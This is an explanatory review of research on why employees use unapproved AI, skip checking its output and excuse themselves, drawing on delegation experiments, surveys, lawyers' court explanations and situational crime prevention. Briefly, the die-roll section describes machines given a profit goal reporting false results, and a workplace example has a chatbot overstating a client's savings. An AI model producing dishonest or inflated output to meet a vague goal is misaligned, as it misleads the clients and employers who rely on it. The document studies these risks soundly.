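The players in these games were less generous to a stranger with a few dollars, but they broke no rule. Some may have stayed ignorant to avoid an unpleasant decision, which is not quite the same as wanting an excuse. Still, the experimenters changed only what players could avoid knowing, and the players behaved worse.

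### Giving a machine a vague goal

More recent experiments come closer to AI use. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had Americans report ten die rolls. For each roll, participants earned as many cents as the number they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which were worth 35 cents if reported honestly and 60 cents if all reported as sixes.

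In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine report them, instructing it in one of three ways. The second study, with 801 people, differed only in letting those with a machine choose whether to use it. The results were very similar.

| How the rolls were reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
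| In person | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| By a machine following rules | Stated what the machine should report for each number on the die | About 75% |
| By a machine learning from examples | Chose one of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
| By a machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Someone who wants to cheat using rules must write an explicit instruction to lie, such as "if the die shows one, report six". A person who turns the dial towards profit writes nothing false and can leave the machine to work out how to make the money. If challenged, or if they feel guilty, they can say that they only asked for a good result. Köbis and colleagues call this plausible deniability. They predicted before running the studies that people would be less honest with the examples and the dial than with the rules.

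In a separate check, most people correctly predicted how the machine would behave after learning from each set of examples, so the vagueness did not need to leave participants unsure to have an effect. It seems to have mattered because it let them avoid saying what they wanted.

The exact percentages deserve some caution because the researchers defined honesty differently for each method. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would be counted as honest about 14% of the time, very close to the 15% in the results. The pattern remained when the researchers analysed the reported rolls themselves and when they changed the dial's labels. But these checks don't rule out that some participants chose a middle setting because it looked like a reasonable compromise and never thought of it as cheating.

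Vagueness can't explain the whole decline either. Honesty fell from 95% to 75% even when people gave the machine explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected, so handing over the task seems to have lowered honesty somewhat by itself. The best evidence on excuses is therefore the first study's comparison between rules and vaguer methods. In the second study, only about half of the participants chose to delegate, and they may have differed from the rest.

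Most office workers instruct a chatbot in ordinary language rather than with a dial. In a third study, 390 people wrote such instructions for the die task. They classified 25% of their own instructions as asking for cheating, about the same as with explicit rules, but independent raters classified 40% that way. There was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked other people. In a fourth study, on declaring income for tax, participants wanted a machine to declare 83% of their income and a human agent to declare 85%.

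*Generative Artificial Intelligence and Ethicality in Entrepreneurs' Creativity* (Mostafiz, Gali and colleagues, 2026) presents a range of 50% to 85% for unethical delegation as if it came from people using models such as GPT-4o to evade tax. The range comes from the example and dial versions of the die task, where a simple algorithm did the reporting. An employer who relied on the paper's summary would expect far more dishonest instructions to chatbots than the experiments found.

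The experiments also don't show what participants were thinking. Köbis and colleagues asked them about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern. If vague goals work by reducing guilt, we would expect people who used the dial to report less of it. Deniability remains the most natural explanation of the results, but the evidence for it comes from participants' behavior rather than their reported emotions.

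The same thing could happen at work without anyone intending to lie. An analyst might ask a chatbot to make a proposal "as convincing as possible", receive a draft that overstates the client's savings, and send it without checking the figures. She didn't ask for a false figure and, because she didn't check, doesn't know she has one. This combines the vague instruction in the die experiments with the unclicked button in the earlier game. Neither experiment tested whether people behave this way when their name is on the document and a client may complain.

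### AI use and corner-cutting at work

Field studies have looked for a link between AI use and misconduct at work. In *The dark side of employee-generative AI collaboration in the workplace* (2025), Hai, Long and colleagues followed 229 hotel and tourism workers in South China over five working days. Mid-afternoon each day, the workers reported how much they had used generative AI in their work. About two hours later, they reported how disconnected they felt from their jobs and whether they had cut corners, ignored company protocols or altered performance numbers. The study collected 1,050 complete daily records.

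People felt more disconnected on days when they used AI more, and they cut more corners on days when they felt more disconnected. The combined effect was small. Each additional point of AI use, on a seven-point scale, was associated through disconnection with about 0.04 points more corner-cutting. The link was stronger for people whose jobs demanded a lot of digital work and undetectable for those whose jobs demanded little.

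The analysis compares the same worker across different days, so the result can't be explained just by careless people liking AI. Busy days could still explain it by leading to both more AI use and more corner-cutting. Hai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure work pressure and that their survey limits causal conclusions. The workers also reported their disconnection and their corner-cutting at the same time, so either could have come first. A table in the paper shows a correlation of −0.37 between the two, although the main analysis finds that they rise together. The minus sign may be a misprint.

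Even if the link is causal, it doesn't involve excuses, because feeling disconnected from one's job is not a reason why a rule wouldn't apply. The questions about corner-cutting also didn't mention AI policy, so a worker could have scored highly by falsifying a sales figure by hand.

Mostafiz and colleagues found that entrepreneurs in India and Bangladesh who used more generative AI also reported more "unethical creativity", meaning inventive ways round accepted moral standards, especially if they were narcissistic or manipulative. They attribute this mainly to excuses, suggesting that such people take credit for what goes well and blame the AI for the rest. But manipulative people may simply find more uses for AI. Entrepreneurs also have no employer whose rules they could break, so the study is a poor guide to staff.

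Zhao, He and Guan (2026) used a stronger design in *The Ethical Costs of Artificial Intelligence*, with two experiments and a survey that followed Chinese and American employees over three rounds. They report that using AI encourages moral relativism, the view that right and wrong depend on the person or the culture. Moral relativism in turn made people more likely to misbehave at work and more lenient towards others who did. The effect was stronger among people whose self-image depended less on being moral.

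This process would differ from neutralization, because an employee who has come to see rules as a matter of opinion needs no excuse for breaking them. Rebutting any excuses she did offer would do little to change her behaviour.

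## What excuses do people give for using unapproved AI or not checking its output?

Employees who use unapproved AI mostly say they need it to get their work done. Lawyers who have filed citations invented by AI mostly say someone else wrote the draft. Neither finding is very solid, because much of the evidence on unapproved tools comes from surveys by companies that sell security software, and the lawyers were explaining themselves to judges who could punish them.

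A motive is also different from an excuse. An employee who says a chatbot saves her two hours a week has given a motive for using it. If she adds that the rule can't apply to her because the company has no approved tool, she has given an excuse. Survey questions often combine the two.

### Reasons for using unapproved tools

Three recent surveys offer evidence on why employees use AI their employer has not approved. BlackFog, which sells software that stops data from leaving company devices, surveyed 2,000 employees of UK and US companies with more than 500 staff; TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026) summarises the results. Neon Cyber, which sells browser security, surveyed 227 US knowledge workers who use AI at work and published the results in *Quantifying Shadow AI Risk in the Browser* (2026). UpGuard (2025), which sells tools for monitoring cyber risk, surveyed 1,020 employed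 people in the US and UK through a paid online panel, as well as 542 security leaders in several countries. All three companies gain if employers conclude that unapproved AI is widespread and that written policy can't contain it.

Necessity is the excuse with the clearest support. In BlackFog's survey, 63% agreed that staff may use AI without the IT department's oversight when the company offers no approved tool. This counts as an excuse in the strict sense because it names a condition under which the rule stops applying. But people whose employer supplies a good approved tool can also agree, so the figure doesn't show how many have acted on that belief. In the same survey, 60% said that using unapproved tools was worth the security risk if it helped them work faster or meet a deadline. That question doesn't separate people who may feel they have no choice because a report is due at five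 from people who are making a trade-off to finish sooner.

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed senior staff at Australian infrastructure organisations, who described why their employees might feel they had no choice but to use unapproved AI. Some databases dated from the 1980s, approved tools could not always handle the available data, and organisations that plan five years ahead were slow to adopt new tools. One interviewee expected to block public tools only after giving staff an approved version, so the excuse that there was no approved option was apparently true at that organisation, and management knew it. However, these are leaders' accounts, and leaders may prefer to think of their staff as resourceful rather than disobedient.

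None of the published survey results shows whether people break AI rules out of loyalty to their firm or team. This is a serious gap, because that excuse, known as "appeal to higher loyalties", had the strongest link with intended violations in Siponen and Vance's study of office security. The closest finding is that 21% of BlackFog's respondents expected their employer to overlook the use of unapproved AI as long as they delivered results. These respondents may think they are serving the company or just that they will get away with it.

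*Effects of Task Type and Organization Identification on Shadow AI Usage* (Huang, 2026) proposes an experiment to study this motive directly. It will compare people who do and do not identify strongly with their organisation, on tasks with a correct answer and tasks that call for a preference. Huang wants to see how they rationalise breaking the rule when resources are short, and whether they feel proud and guilty at the same time. Huang has published the design but no results.

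UpGuard instead emphasises employees' confidence in their own judgement. Its survey found that employees who had received AI safety training, and who said they understood the risks better, used unapproved tools most often. CIO Dive reports UpGuard's explanation that these employees think they know enough to manage the risks. In a later commentary, UpGuard (2026) adds that AI experts and executives feel they have the authority to exempt themselves. The excuse would be something like "that rule is for people who don't know what they're doing." It doesn't fit neatly into any of the seven techniques, but it is closest to denial of injury because the speaker claims that her own use doesn't carry the usual danger.

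The explanation is plausible, but the correlation could also arise because heavy AI users are more likely to seek out training and remember it. Greg Pollock, UpGuard's head of research, says that training "increases" unapproved use, but a one-time survey can't establish that.

Neon Cyber's survey comes closer to the excuse that a breach does no real harm. In it, 41.9% said they would put work data into an unapproved tool of their own "just this once" (Monsanto, 2026, *Employees know about company AI policies, but break them anyway*). They may think that one lapse is harmless, or that their good record makes up for it, as in the metaphor of the ledger. The phrase "just this once" may also have raised the number, because it gives respondents an excuse. Neon Cyber could have measured this effect by leaving the phrase out for half of them.

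In Neon Cyber's survey, 63% of respondents said they had a clear AI policy and understood it. Of those, 48.3% admitted to knowingly breaching it, which is about 69 people, or 30% of the sample. Monsanto reports the 48.3%, the survey's best-known figure, as if it applied to US knowledge employees in general. Neutralization theory is about people like those 69, who knew the rule and broke it, but Neon Cyber's report doesn't give their reasons separately. Neon Cyber, which sells enforcement, concludes that employers lack it, but these employees might equally have lacked a usable approved tool.

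Managers also play down the harm. One of the leaders interviewed by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues called the incidents at their organisation "real benign stuff", and another said "the risk is minimal". The same study reported that staff had shared code containing personal information, a privacy breach, and that one organisation's data-loss software had raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Employees who hear their managers call uploads harmless can use the same excuse.

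Employees who say "my managers do it" are using an excuse called condemning the condemners, and many of them are right about their managers. In BlackFog's survey, 69% of presidents and C-level executives thought speed outweighed privacy or security, compared with 38% of junior staff. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports that 93% of the executives and senior managers in the Cybernews survey used unapproved AI. UpGuard's *The State of Shadow AI* reports that 88% of security leaders and 81% of employees did so. UpGuard's results on rank are less clear than its press release suggests, because CIO Dive reports that executives had the highest *regular* use while middle managers and junior employees had the highest use overall.

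This evidence shows that employees could use the excuse, but not how often they do, because the surveys report what managers do and not whether employees cite it as a reason. Several interviewees in the Australian study said executives' enthusiasm for AI had made people feel free to experiment. That enthusiasm may be closer to permission than to hypocrisy. If a director praises a team for its clever use of ChatGPT, a team member could reasonably conclude that the written ban is no longer enforced.

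Some employees may not need an excuse. CalypsoAI, an AI security company, found that 30% of frontline staff don't care about their company's AI policy and 37% wouldn't feel guilty about breaking it, according to HCAMag's *Employees eye shortcuts despite company AI rules, report says*. Neutralization theory explains little about people who never accepted the rule. But a good excuse also removes guilt, so the 37% may include people who usually accept the rule and already have an excuse for breaking it. Another 21% said the policy was unclear, so they used AI as they wished. This excuse is a denial of responsibility, which an employer can address by writing a clearer policy.

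### Secret use under a ban

*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* reports interviews with 39 blind and low-vision software professionals. Eight worked for companies that prohibited generative AI altogether, and five of those eight admitted using it anyway. Three participants said they used a personal laptop to keep it off company devices.

Their reasons sound like ordinary claims of necessity. One asked whether to use AI "behind the scenes" and keep the job, or obey and be slower than everyone else. Another said they would try not to use it unless "absolutely forced into it" by something inaccessible at work. A third denied any malicious intent. A manager might well have been sceptical if the analyst with half an hour to finish her report had said the same things.

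An AI ban takes a convenience from most staff, but it takes something closer to an accommodation from visually impaired employees. A sighted programmer can often spot a missing bracket at a glance. One participant described going through 1,000 lines character by character with a screen reader, which could take a whole day, until ChatGPT found the missing parentheses on line 998. Others used AI to read diagrams and screenshots that colleagues had sent without a description. Some had previously relied on sighted colleagues for this and worried about seeming a burden. The researchers argue that employers should allow AI as a flexible accommodation and check that approved tools are accessible. One participant couldn't use the chatbot his company had built for staff because it didn't work with his screen reader.

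Even so, a client whose confidential code ends up in a personal AI account faces the same risk even if the employee had a fair motive. The employer can protect the client and treat the employee fairly by supplying an accessible tool that keeps the data inside the company. Until it does, "I had no choice" is at least partly true. Soliman and Mohammadnazar's suggestion to treat excuses as provisional pleas fits these cases well.

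One interview participant also made an excuse for concealing how they used AI. Their employer allowed only certain AI models, and they kept their description of their use vague because they feared that details would bring restrictions. They said they didn't think it was a lie, only "a beginner-friendly version" of what they planned to do. One participant who sometimes had other employees reporting to them had ignored unauthorised use several times, and expected to keep doing so as long as people used AI responsibly and their work improved.

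The study included only eight people under bans, too few to estimate how common secret use is. The researchers found many of their participants through professional contacts and mailing lists, and interviewed most of them in 2024. The study is still useful because it shows how a rule can burden some employees much more than the people who wrote it.

### Why people hide their use of AI

Some employees hide their use of AI even though they have broken no rule. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, more employees had avoided revealing their use of AI than had broken a policy. Someone who uses an approved tool as intended may still keep quiet about it to avoid looking lazy.

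That fear is realistic. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with more than 4,400 people. In the first, described in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025), 497 participants imagined using either generative AI or an ordinary dashboard tool for a work task. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, more replaceable, less competent and less diligent. They also said they would be less likely to tell anyone how they had done the task.

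In the second experiment, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from a coworker, or no help. They rated those who had used AI as lazier and less competent than the others. The 384 versions of the description varied the employee's age, gender and occupation, but these details made no difference to the ratings.

In the third experiment, 801 people did a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Another 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and chose between a candidate who used AI daily and one who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well their candidate had performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to pick the candidate who didn't either, while those who used it often were more likely to pick the daily user.

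In the fourth experiment, with 1,006 people, the penalty disappeared when the job was a digital task well suited to AI, such as sending personalised emails. AI users even seemed slightly better suited to the job. All four experiments used online participants, and those who rated or hired AI users were judging strangers. Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker among people who know each other, as people in most offices do.

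*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less if that person disclosed using AI. This held for supervisors, analysts, professors and others, and for both voluntary and mandatory disclosure. However, trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the person disclosed it.

*Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025) suggests that disclosing AI use may be better than hiding it, but that depends on the chance of being found out. If an employee who is found out loses twice as much trust as one who discloses, hiding AI use loses less trust on average whenever the chance of being found out is below one half. For a routine email or a tidied-up paragraph, the chance is probably far lower than that. An employee who hides AI use may be making a sensible calculation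 about their reputation, even if their employer would rather know.

Schilke and Reimann's follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), helps explain the loss of trust. When someone disclosed using AI, others saw the way the work was done as less typical, the person as less committed to the job, and the result as less authentically theirs. These judgements could soften as AI use becomes normal. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that colleagues already learn less from knowing who uses AI than they once did, and that they also respond to the results of AI-assisted work. But the penalty still appeared in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, where 1,030 people judged advertisements for fictitious family doctors and rated those who said they used AI as less warm and less competent. Patients choosing a doctor may be stricter than office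 colleagues.

Fear of looking lazy is a reason people hide AI use rather than an excuse for breaking a rule, but it can still lead to breaches. An analyst who doesn't want colleagues to know that AI wrote her summary can't easily ask one of them to check it for AI errors. The blind professionals faced a similar problem. They used AI partly to avoid asking sighted colleagues for help, but then needed those colleagues to check the AI's description of a diagram.

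### What lawyers tell the courts

Court records contain some of the most detailed explanations for unchecked AI output. For 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, reporters started with a database of AI errors in court filings and pulled the records of dozens of cases in which a lawyer had formally explained or apologised. The table sorts 13 of the explanations in the article. Most lawyers gave more than one reason, so the counts add up to more than 13.

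| Explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else wrote the draft or supplied the citations | 7 | A Florida lawyer filed a contract paralegal's draft without reviewing the authorities it cited |
| Software or computers misled them or failed | 5 | Michigan lawyers lost their internet connection as a midnight deadline approached |
| They were short of time | 4 | An Indiana lawyer had three days to file a brief |
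| They did not understand that AI invents sources | 4 | A New York lawyer had "no idea" that such tools could fabricate cases |
| Illness or bereavement | 2 | Another New York lawyer had recently lost a spouse |
| None of these | 1 | A California lawyer described an AI-written petition as a "legal experiment" |

Some of these classifications are debatable. A Texas lawyer's clerk rushed to finish a document that she wrongly believed was due that day, which is counted here as time pressure. A Louisiana lawyer's explanation is counted as blaming someone else because she said a colleague had produced the citations, but she put more weight on her own misunderstanding of the research tool Westlaw Precision. Moving both cases to other categories would leave three cases of time pressure and six of blaming someone else, which would still be the most common explanation. 404 Media also found that blaming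 someone else was the most common explanation in the larger set of cases it examined.

Nearly all of these excuses deny responsibility or claim necessity. None of the 13 lawyers told the court that invented citations did no harm. The Florida lawyer came close to using the "metaphor of the ledger", the excuse that good deeds offset bad ones, when he pointed out that he was handling the case for free and had paid for the paralegal himself.

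Many of the explanations account for the error but not for the missing check. If a paralegal wrote the brief, the lawyer had more reason to look up the cases, since he hadn't done the research. The Florida lawyer read and finalised the draft, and the bereaved New York lawyer also reviewed one, but neither checked the citations. An Arizona attorney said the firm had relied on the brief writer's "professionalism and prior performance", which may well have been sincere. People who trust a draft have no guilt to suppress, so their mistake resembles automation bias, except that they trusted a person rather than a machine.

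Not knowing that AI invents sources has a similar weakness as an excuse. It can explain why a lawyer thought it was safe to skip the check, but lawyers should read every case they cite, however they found it. A federal appeals panel wrote that a competent and diligent attorney "must also read and reason", in a decision described by Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. The New York lawyer who had "no idea" that AI could fabricate cases may still have known that he was supposed to read the ones he cited.

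Others had received a warning. A lawyer in Washington, DC, had used the legal research company Lexis's AI tool without any trouble, and admitted not heeding its warning about checking citations. Months of good results may have made the warning easy to ignore. The lawyer also mentioned two editing programs and a day spent with IT staff trying to find out what had gone wrong.

### How far to trust these explanations

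A lawyer's statement to a judge is poor evidence of what the lawyer was thinking when filing the brief. The lawyer writes it after the error has come to light, often with advice, and wants to avoid a fine or worse. Claiming to have trusted an assistant is safer than admitting to a calculated risk, such as assuming that nobody would read the footnotes.

One of the lawyers, a Hawaii lawyer whom a court fined $100, explained the same conduct differently to the judge and to a journalist. The lawyer told the judge that they had trusted a colleague hired by the day and had failed to ensure that every citation was accurate. On the phone to 404 Media, the lawyer said that nearly every lawyer uses AI to some degree and that it is only a problem if they get caught. The second explanation, that everyone does it, is a more familiar kind of neutralization, and the lawyer gave it only to the journalist.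 It still came after the filing, so it doesn't show what the lawyer thought beforehand either.

Some explanations are false or at least unconvincing. The appeals panel quoted by Steptoe criticised lawyers for passing off an AI hallucination as a typographical error. Other explanations are true but irrelevant. The Texas lawyer supported his account of computer trouble with a $480 invoice, which included work on a printer and screen brightness. The invoice is decent evidence that his computers needed attention, but it doesn't explain why he read a draft without checking the cases it cited. Bereavement is both a true and a relevant explanation, since grief plausibly makes people miss things, so calling it a neutralization would be unkind and probably wrong.

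The cases are also a skewed sample, because 404 Media looked for lawyers who had explained themselves, and its reporters were interested in elaborate excuses. Lawyers who skipped the check but happened to cite real cases never had to explain anything. There may be many more of them, and they may justify skipping it to themselves quite differently.

Many of the lawyers in such cases aren't employees in the usual sense. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn (2025) examined 114 US cases involving 129 firms and public bodies. Half were solo practices, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. A solo lawyer has no employer whose AI policy they could break, though professional rules still require them to check what they file. They can't say that their managers do it, and they may have no colleague to check their work. Staff at a large company are likely to have different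 excuses. These shares don't show that small firms are more careless, because Pfefferkorn didn't compare them with the number of lawyers in small firms who use AI.

### Excuses that point to a fixable problem

An employer can learn from an excuse without knowing whether it is sincere. If several people in one department say that the approved chatbot can't open their files, the employer can test it with those files. It can also check complaints that a tool doesn't work with a screen reader or that a policy is unclear. Fixing the cause also removes the excuse for anyone who was using the complaint as cover.

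Employers can do less about time pressure. The Indiana lawyer could not change the court's three-day deadline, but a firm can set its own deadline a day earlier. That would also have helped the Michigan lawyers when their connection failed. Managers set many office deadlines themselves. If a manager allows half an hour for a summary that takes an hour to check, an employee who says "I can check it or send it on time" has a valid complaint about the schedule.

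The excuse that someone else wrote the draft suggests a need for checks when a document changes hands. The Texas lawyer's responses included banning his staff from using AI "without exception" and requiring anyone who helps draft a document to give him a printout of every case it cites, with the relevant passage marked. A clerk could break the written ban without his noticing. The printout requirement changes the task, because nobody can print a case that doesn't exist. A clerk could still mark an irrelevant passage, but the lawyer would have it in front of him.

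The California lawyer whose case opens 404 Media's article said he had already taken steps to educate himself about AI. That education should help if he really didn't know that AI fabricates quotations. It would do little for the lawyer in Washington, who went ahead despite a warning from Lexis.

Some excuses are much harder for an employer to address. A clearer policy will not persuade executives who believe they understand the risks, and a better approved tool may not interest them if they prefer their own. A control that works even when they ignore its message would have to apply to their accounts too, and executives often decide whether it does.

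## How does situational crime prevention work, and which of its techniques go beyond exhortation?

A crime needs an opportunity as well as a person willing to commit it. The British criminologist Ronald Clarke focused on the opportunity, at a time when criminologists had long studied how upbringing or character leads someone to offend. In 1971 he and a colleague reported that the regimes of training schools for young offenders explained absconding better than the absconders' personalities and backgrounds did. A school might therefore reduce absconding without changing anyone's character. Clarke later applied the same idea to ordinary crime under the name situational crime prevention.

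Clarke (1980), in *Situational crime prevention*, mentions road humps, which can be invented without a sophisticated theory of speeding. They also pass the design-change test, since a driver who ignores the warning sign still has to slow down. Clarke's 1983 definition, which Evidence-Based Policing's *Refresher* quotes, calls for lasting changes to the immediate environment that reduce opportunities and increase risks "as perceived by a wide range of offenders". Because deterrence depends on perceived risk, software that logs every upload to a chatbot won't deter an employee who doesn't know about it, though it may help an employer investigate a leak.

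### The 25 techniques

Clarke extended his list of techniques as researchers began studying new kinds of crime. *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions* (Cornish and Clarke, 2003) expanded it to 25, in five groups of five. The last column of the table adds hypothetical examples for AI at work.

| Strategy | Techniques | Example from ordinary crime | Possible version for AI at work |
|---|---|---|---|
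| Increase the effort | Harden targets, control access, screen exits, deflect offenders, control tools and weapons | Steering-column locks | A filter removes account numbers before a prompt leaves the company |
| Increase the risks | Extend guardianship, assist natural surveillance, reduce anonymity, use place managers, strengthen formal surveillance | Two clerks in a convenience store | A colleague compares some of the report's figures with the source |
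| Reduce the rewards | Conceal targets, remove targets, identify property, disrupt markets, deny benefits | Ink tags that ruin stolen clothes | Reports without sources come back to the writer, so skipping the check saves no time |
| Reduce provocations | Reduce frustration and stress, avoid disputes, reduce emotional arousal, neutralize peer pressure, discourage imitation | Efficient queues and polite service | The approved tool opens large files without crashing |
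| Remove excuses | Set rules, post instructions, alert conscience, assist compliance, control drugs and alcohol | Litter bins | The approved tool sits inside the program where staff already work |

None of the examples in the last column depends on persuading anyone, but the groups don't sort neatly into persuasion and design. For instance, Cornish and Clarke's examples of neutralizing peer pressure include the slogan "Idiots drink and drive", which is pure exhortation.

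### Wortley and the provocations

Clarke's 1997 list had 16 techniques and no group for provocations. Richard Wortley, who studied prisons, objected that it treated every offender as already wanting to offend and looking for a chance. He argued that a situation can also make people want to offend. It can remind them of an offence, put social pressure on them, weaken their sense that the act is wrong, or frustrate them until they react. In his two-stage model, they weigh the benefits and drawbacks only after that.

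All of these have office counterparts. An analyst gets the idea of using a chatbot from seeing colleagues use one, and she is under pressure because her manager wants the report by five. If the approved tool then fails to open her file, she is frustrated as well.

Cornish and Clarke accepted most of Wortley's practical suggestions but doubted that provocations explain much crime. They thought people bring long-standing needs into a situation, and that most irritations have little effect unless they are repeated and hard to escape, as in prison. They preferred to keep assuming that offenders are already motivated, partly because programmes that try to change motivation tend to lose their focus.

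Their doubts apply less to AI use at work. An office is less confining than a prison, but they acknowledge that people have less choice over where they work than over where they shop or drink. An employee who has to use a slow tool under daily deadlines is repeatedly frustrated by it and can't easily avoid it.

### Which ways of removing excuses change the setting?

Cornish and Clarke associate excuses with what they call the mundane offender, a basically law-abiding person who cheats on expenses, speeds or pilfers from work. Such people need excuses because they have a conscience. Removing excuses will hardly affect a committed thief, who doesn't need them. Most employees who break AI rules look much more like the mundane offender.

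Cornish and Clarke say it is unclear how the techniques work and how powerful they are, even for mundane offenders. They suggest that people usually settle their moral doubts before they reach the scene. But a mundane offender's decision is still provisional, so something at the scene may change it. The five techniques are meant to change it in very different ways.

Setting rules includes measures such as rental agreements and harassment codes. The equivalent for AI use is a written policy on tools and data, which removes the excuse "nobody told me" but does not pass the design-change test on its own. Cornish and Clarke add that petty or plainly unenforceable rules may provoke even mundane offenders.

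Posting instructions puts the rule where people might break it, as a "No Parking" sign does. NSCR's *What Works in Situational Cybercrime Prevention?* (2021), a factsheet from a Dutch research institute, compares online warning banners to such signs. Criminologists have used the banners either to remove an excuse or to make offenders think they will be caught. Both uses depend on someone reading the banner. If a banner truthfully warns that a reviewer will see every prompt, the review is a design change that continues even if the employee stops noticing the banner.

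Alerting conscience means appealing to people's conscience at the moment they act. Cornish and Clarke's examples are roadside boards that display a driver's speed and signatures on customs declarations. The board is only exhortation, because a driver can pass it without slowing down. The signature goes partly beyond exhortation, because it also leaves a record that may count against someone who signed without reading. Hinduja and Kooi (2013), in *Curtailing cyber and information security vulnerabilities through situational crime prevention*, question whether information sessions belong in this category. Such sessions try to change a person's long-term disposition, which situational prevention set out to avoid. A lunchtime talk on responsible AI would have the same problem.

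Assisting compliance makes the permitted act easier. Examples include litter bins, public lavatories and quick library checkouts, none of which rely on a message that people can ignore. A litter bin also makes the excuse "there was nowhere to put it" untrue, whereas a sign can only discourage people from using it. Similarly, "I had no choice" is untrue when staff have an approved chatbot that opens the files they actually use.

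This technique passes the test because it doesn't rely on persuasion, but it can still fail, as when people drop rubbish beside bins. When such a measure works, it is hard to tell why. Cornish and Clarke observe that a slow library checkout gives people a reason to walk out with a book, but also suggests that the staff are too busy to watch them. If a faster checkout reduced theft, people might have had less reason to take books, or they might have thought the staff were more likely to notice. Similarly, a fall in shadow AI after an employer supplied a good tool would not prove that excuses had caused the earlier use, because the approved tool might have become the quicker option.

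The last technique is controlling drugs and alcohol, which earlier lists called controlling disinhibitors. A bartender who refuses to serve a drunk customer changes what the customer can do, while a breathalyser on the pub wall only gives the customer information. AI use has no obvious equivalent, although the dial in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues is loosely similar, since it let people seek a dishonest profit without saying so. Removing such vague options from a tool would be a design change.

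### From street crime to office computers

*Understanding the Perpetration of Employee Computer Crime in the Organisational Context* (Willison, 2006) applies the 25 techniques to offences by staff. It takes safeguards from an international standard on information security, adds a few more, and sorts them by technique.

The name of a technique is a poor guide to whether a control goes beyond exhortation. Willison lists security education under both target hardening and assisting compliance, but by the design-change test it is exhortation in both places. Single sign-on, which gives staff one login for many systems, also appears under assisting compliance, but it passes the test because it saves effort whether or not the employee cares about security.

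Willison's table has no safeguards for reducing frustration and stress, avoiding disputes, reducing emotional arousal or neutralizing peer pressure. Willison expected some gaps, since criminologists developed the techniques for very different places, and suggested examining them in future research. For AI use, frustration and stress may be the most serious gap, because employees often complain about slow tools and short deadlines. A security team that relied only on such a table could lock down the browser without asking why people wanted to leave the approved tool.

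Willison thought removing excuses had great potential in information security, but proposed it as a subject for research and did not test it. In a later paper, Willison and Mikko Siponen also argued for using situational prevention against insiders, again without a trial.

*An Insider Threat Neutralisation Mitigation model predicated on Cognitive Dissonance (ITNMCD)* (Padayachee, 2015) describes a simple prototype that plants fake client records among the real ones in a database. An employee who tries to open a fake record gets a warning, then sees a banner about proper use while viewing it. When she closes the record, the system prompts her to say why she opened it. Padayachee also planned warnings that would challenge the employee's particular justification, but the prototype did not demonstrate them. The aim is to make the employee notice the conflict between what she did and what she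 believes.

The idea draws on experiments about hypocrisy. In one, people signed a statement in favour of saving water and then had to confront their own waste. According to Padayachee, this kind of self-persuasion worked better than an ordinary information campaign. But people can also reduce the discomfort of hypocrisy by finding another excuse, and the model allows for that.

Padayachee invited 200 people to evaluate the proposal. The 25 who responded, all security practitioners, watched videos of the prototype and gave their opinions. All but one agreed that cognitive dissonance might help encourage compliance, but only 60% thought the model would deter insiders from abusing their access. The model scored 86% for viability, 58% for effectiveness and 24% for usability. No employee used it at work, so the results don't show whether it changes behaviour.

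One participant reasonably asked why opening a fake record would be suspicious if it looks real and opening such records is part of the job. The same objection applies to the analyst, who is allowed to open her client's file and breaks the rule only when she pastes it elsewhere. Most of what the prototype does after detecting someone is also exhortation, since an employee can dismiss the warning and give any justification she likes.

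### The analyst's episode as a crime script

A crime script breaks an offence into steps so that someone can look for a control at each one. Cornish borrowed the idea in 1994 from cognitive science, where a script is a person's knowledge of how a familiar event unfolds, such as finding a table, ordering, eating and then paying at a restaurant. Early steps make later ones possible, so blocking an early step can prevent the rest.

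Willison wrote a step-by-step script of a fraud described in a 1998 report by the UK's Audit Commission. A local council employee knew that colleagues left their computers unlocked when they went out. He waited until the office was empty, used their machines to create and approve fictitious invoices, and took £15,000. Willison matched the steps with controls such as staggered breaks, screens that lock automatically and a second signature for each new account.

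Willison left the control for "entry" blank because an employee is already allowed in. The script assumes that the man took the job to steal, so it begins with screening applicants. Screening would not stop the analyst, who had no plan to break a rule when she came to work. Her script starts when she opens the chatbot. The controls below are hypothetical.

| What the analyst does | Possible control | Excuse it removes |
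|---|---|---|
| Opens her personal chatbot account | The approved tool sits inside the spreadsheet program and needs no extra login | "There's no other way to get this done by five." |
| Opens the client's sales file | Client files open in a separate workspace under the client's name | "I didn't realise this was client data." |
| Pastes the data into the chatbot | Software stops the paste, lists the customer names it found and offers to move the text to the approved tool | "It's only a sales table." |
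| Asks for a summary | The approved tool links every figure to the row it came from | "I can't read all this by five." |
| Copies the summary into the report | Each figure stays marked as unchecked until she opens its source, and the file records that she did | "If the numbers are wrong, that's the chatbot's doing." |
| Sends the report | The schedule reserves time for a colleague to check a sample of figures, and the report can't go out before then | "I can check it or send it on time, not both." |

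Scripting the episode shows two separate violations. The controls on opening the chatbot, opening the file and pasting the data protect the client's confidentiality, while the remaining controls protect the report's accuracy. An employer that only supplies an excellent approved tool may keep its data safe but still send out just as many unchecked summaries.

Skipping a check is also harder to script than an invoice fraud because it is an omission. A list of the analyst's actions goes from copying the summary to sending the report, with no suspicious step in between. To find the missing check, someone has to list the steps the work should include and compare the two lists.

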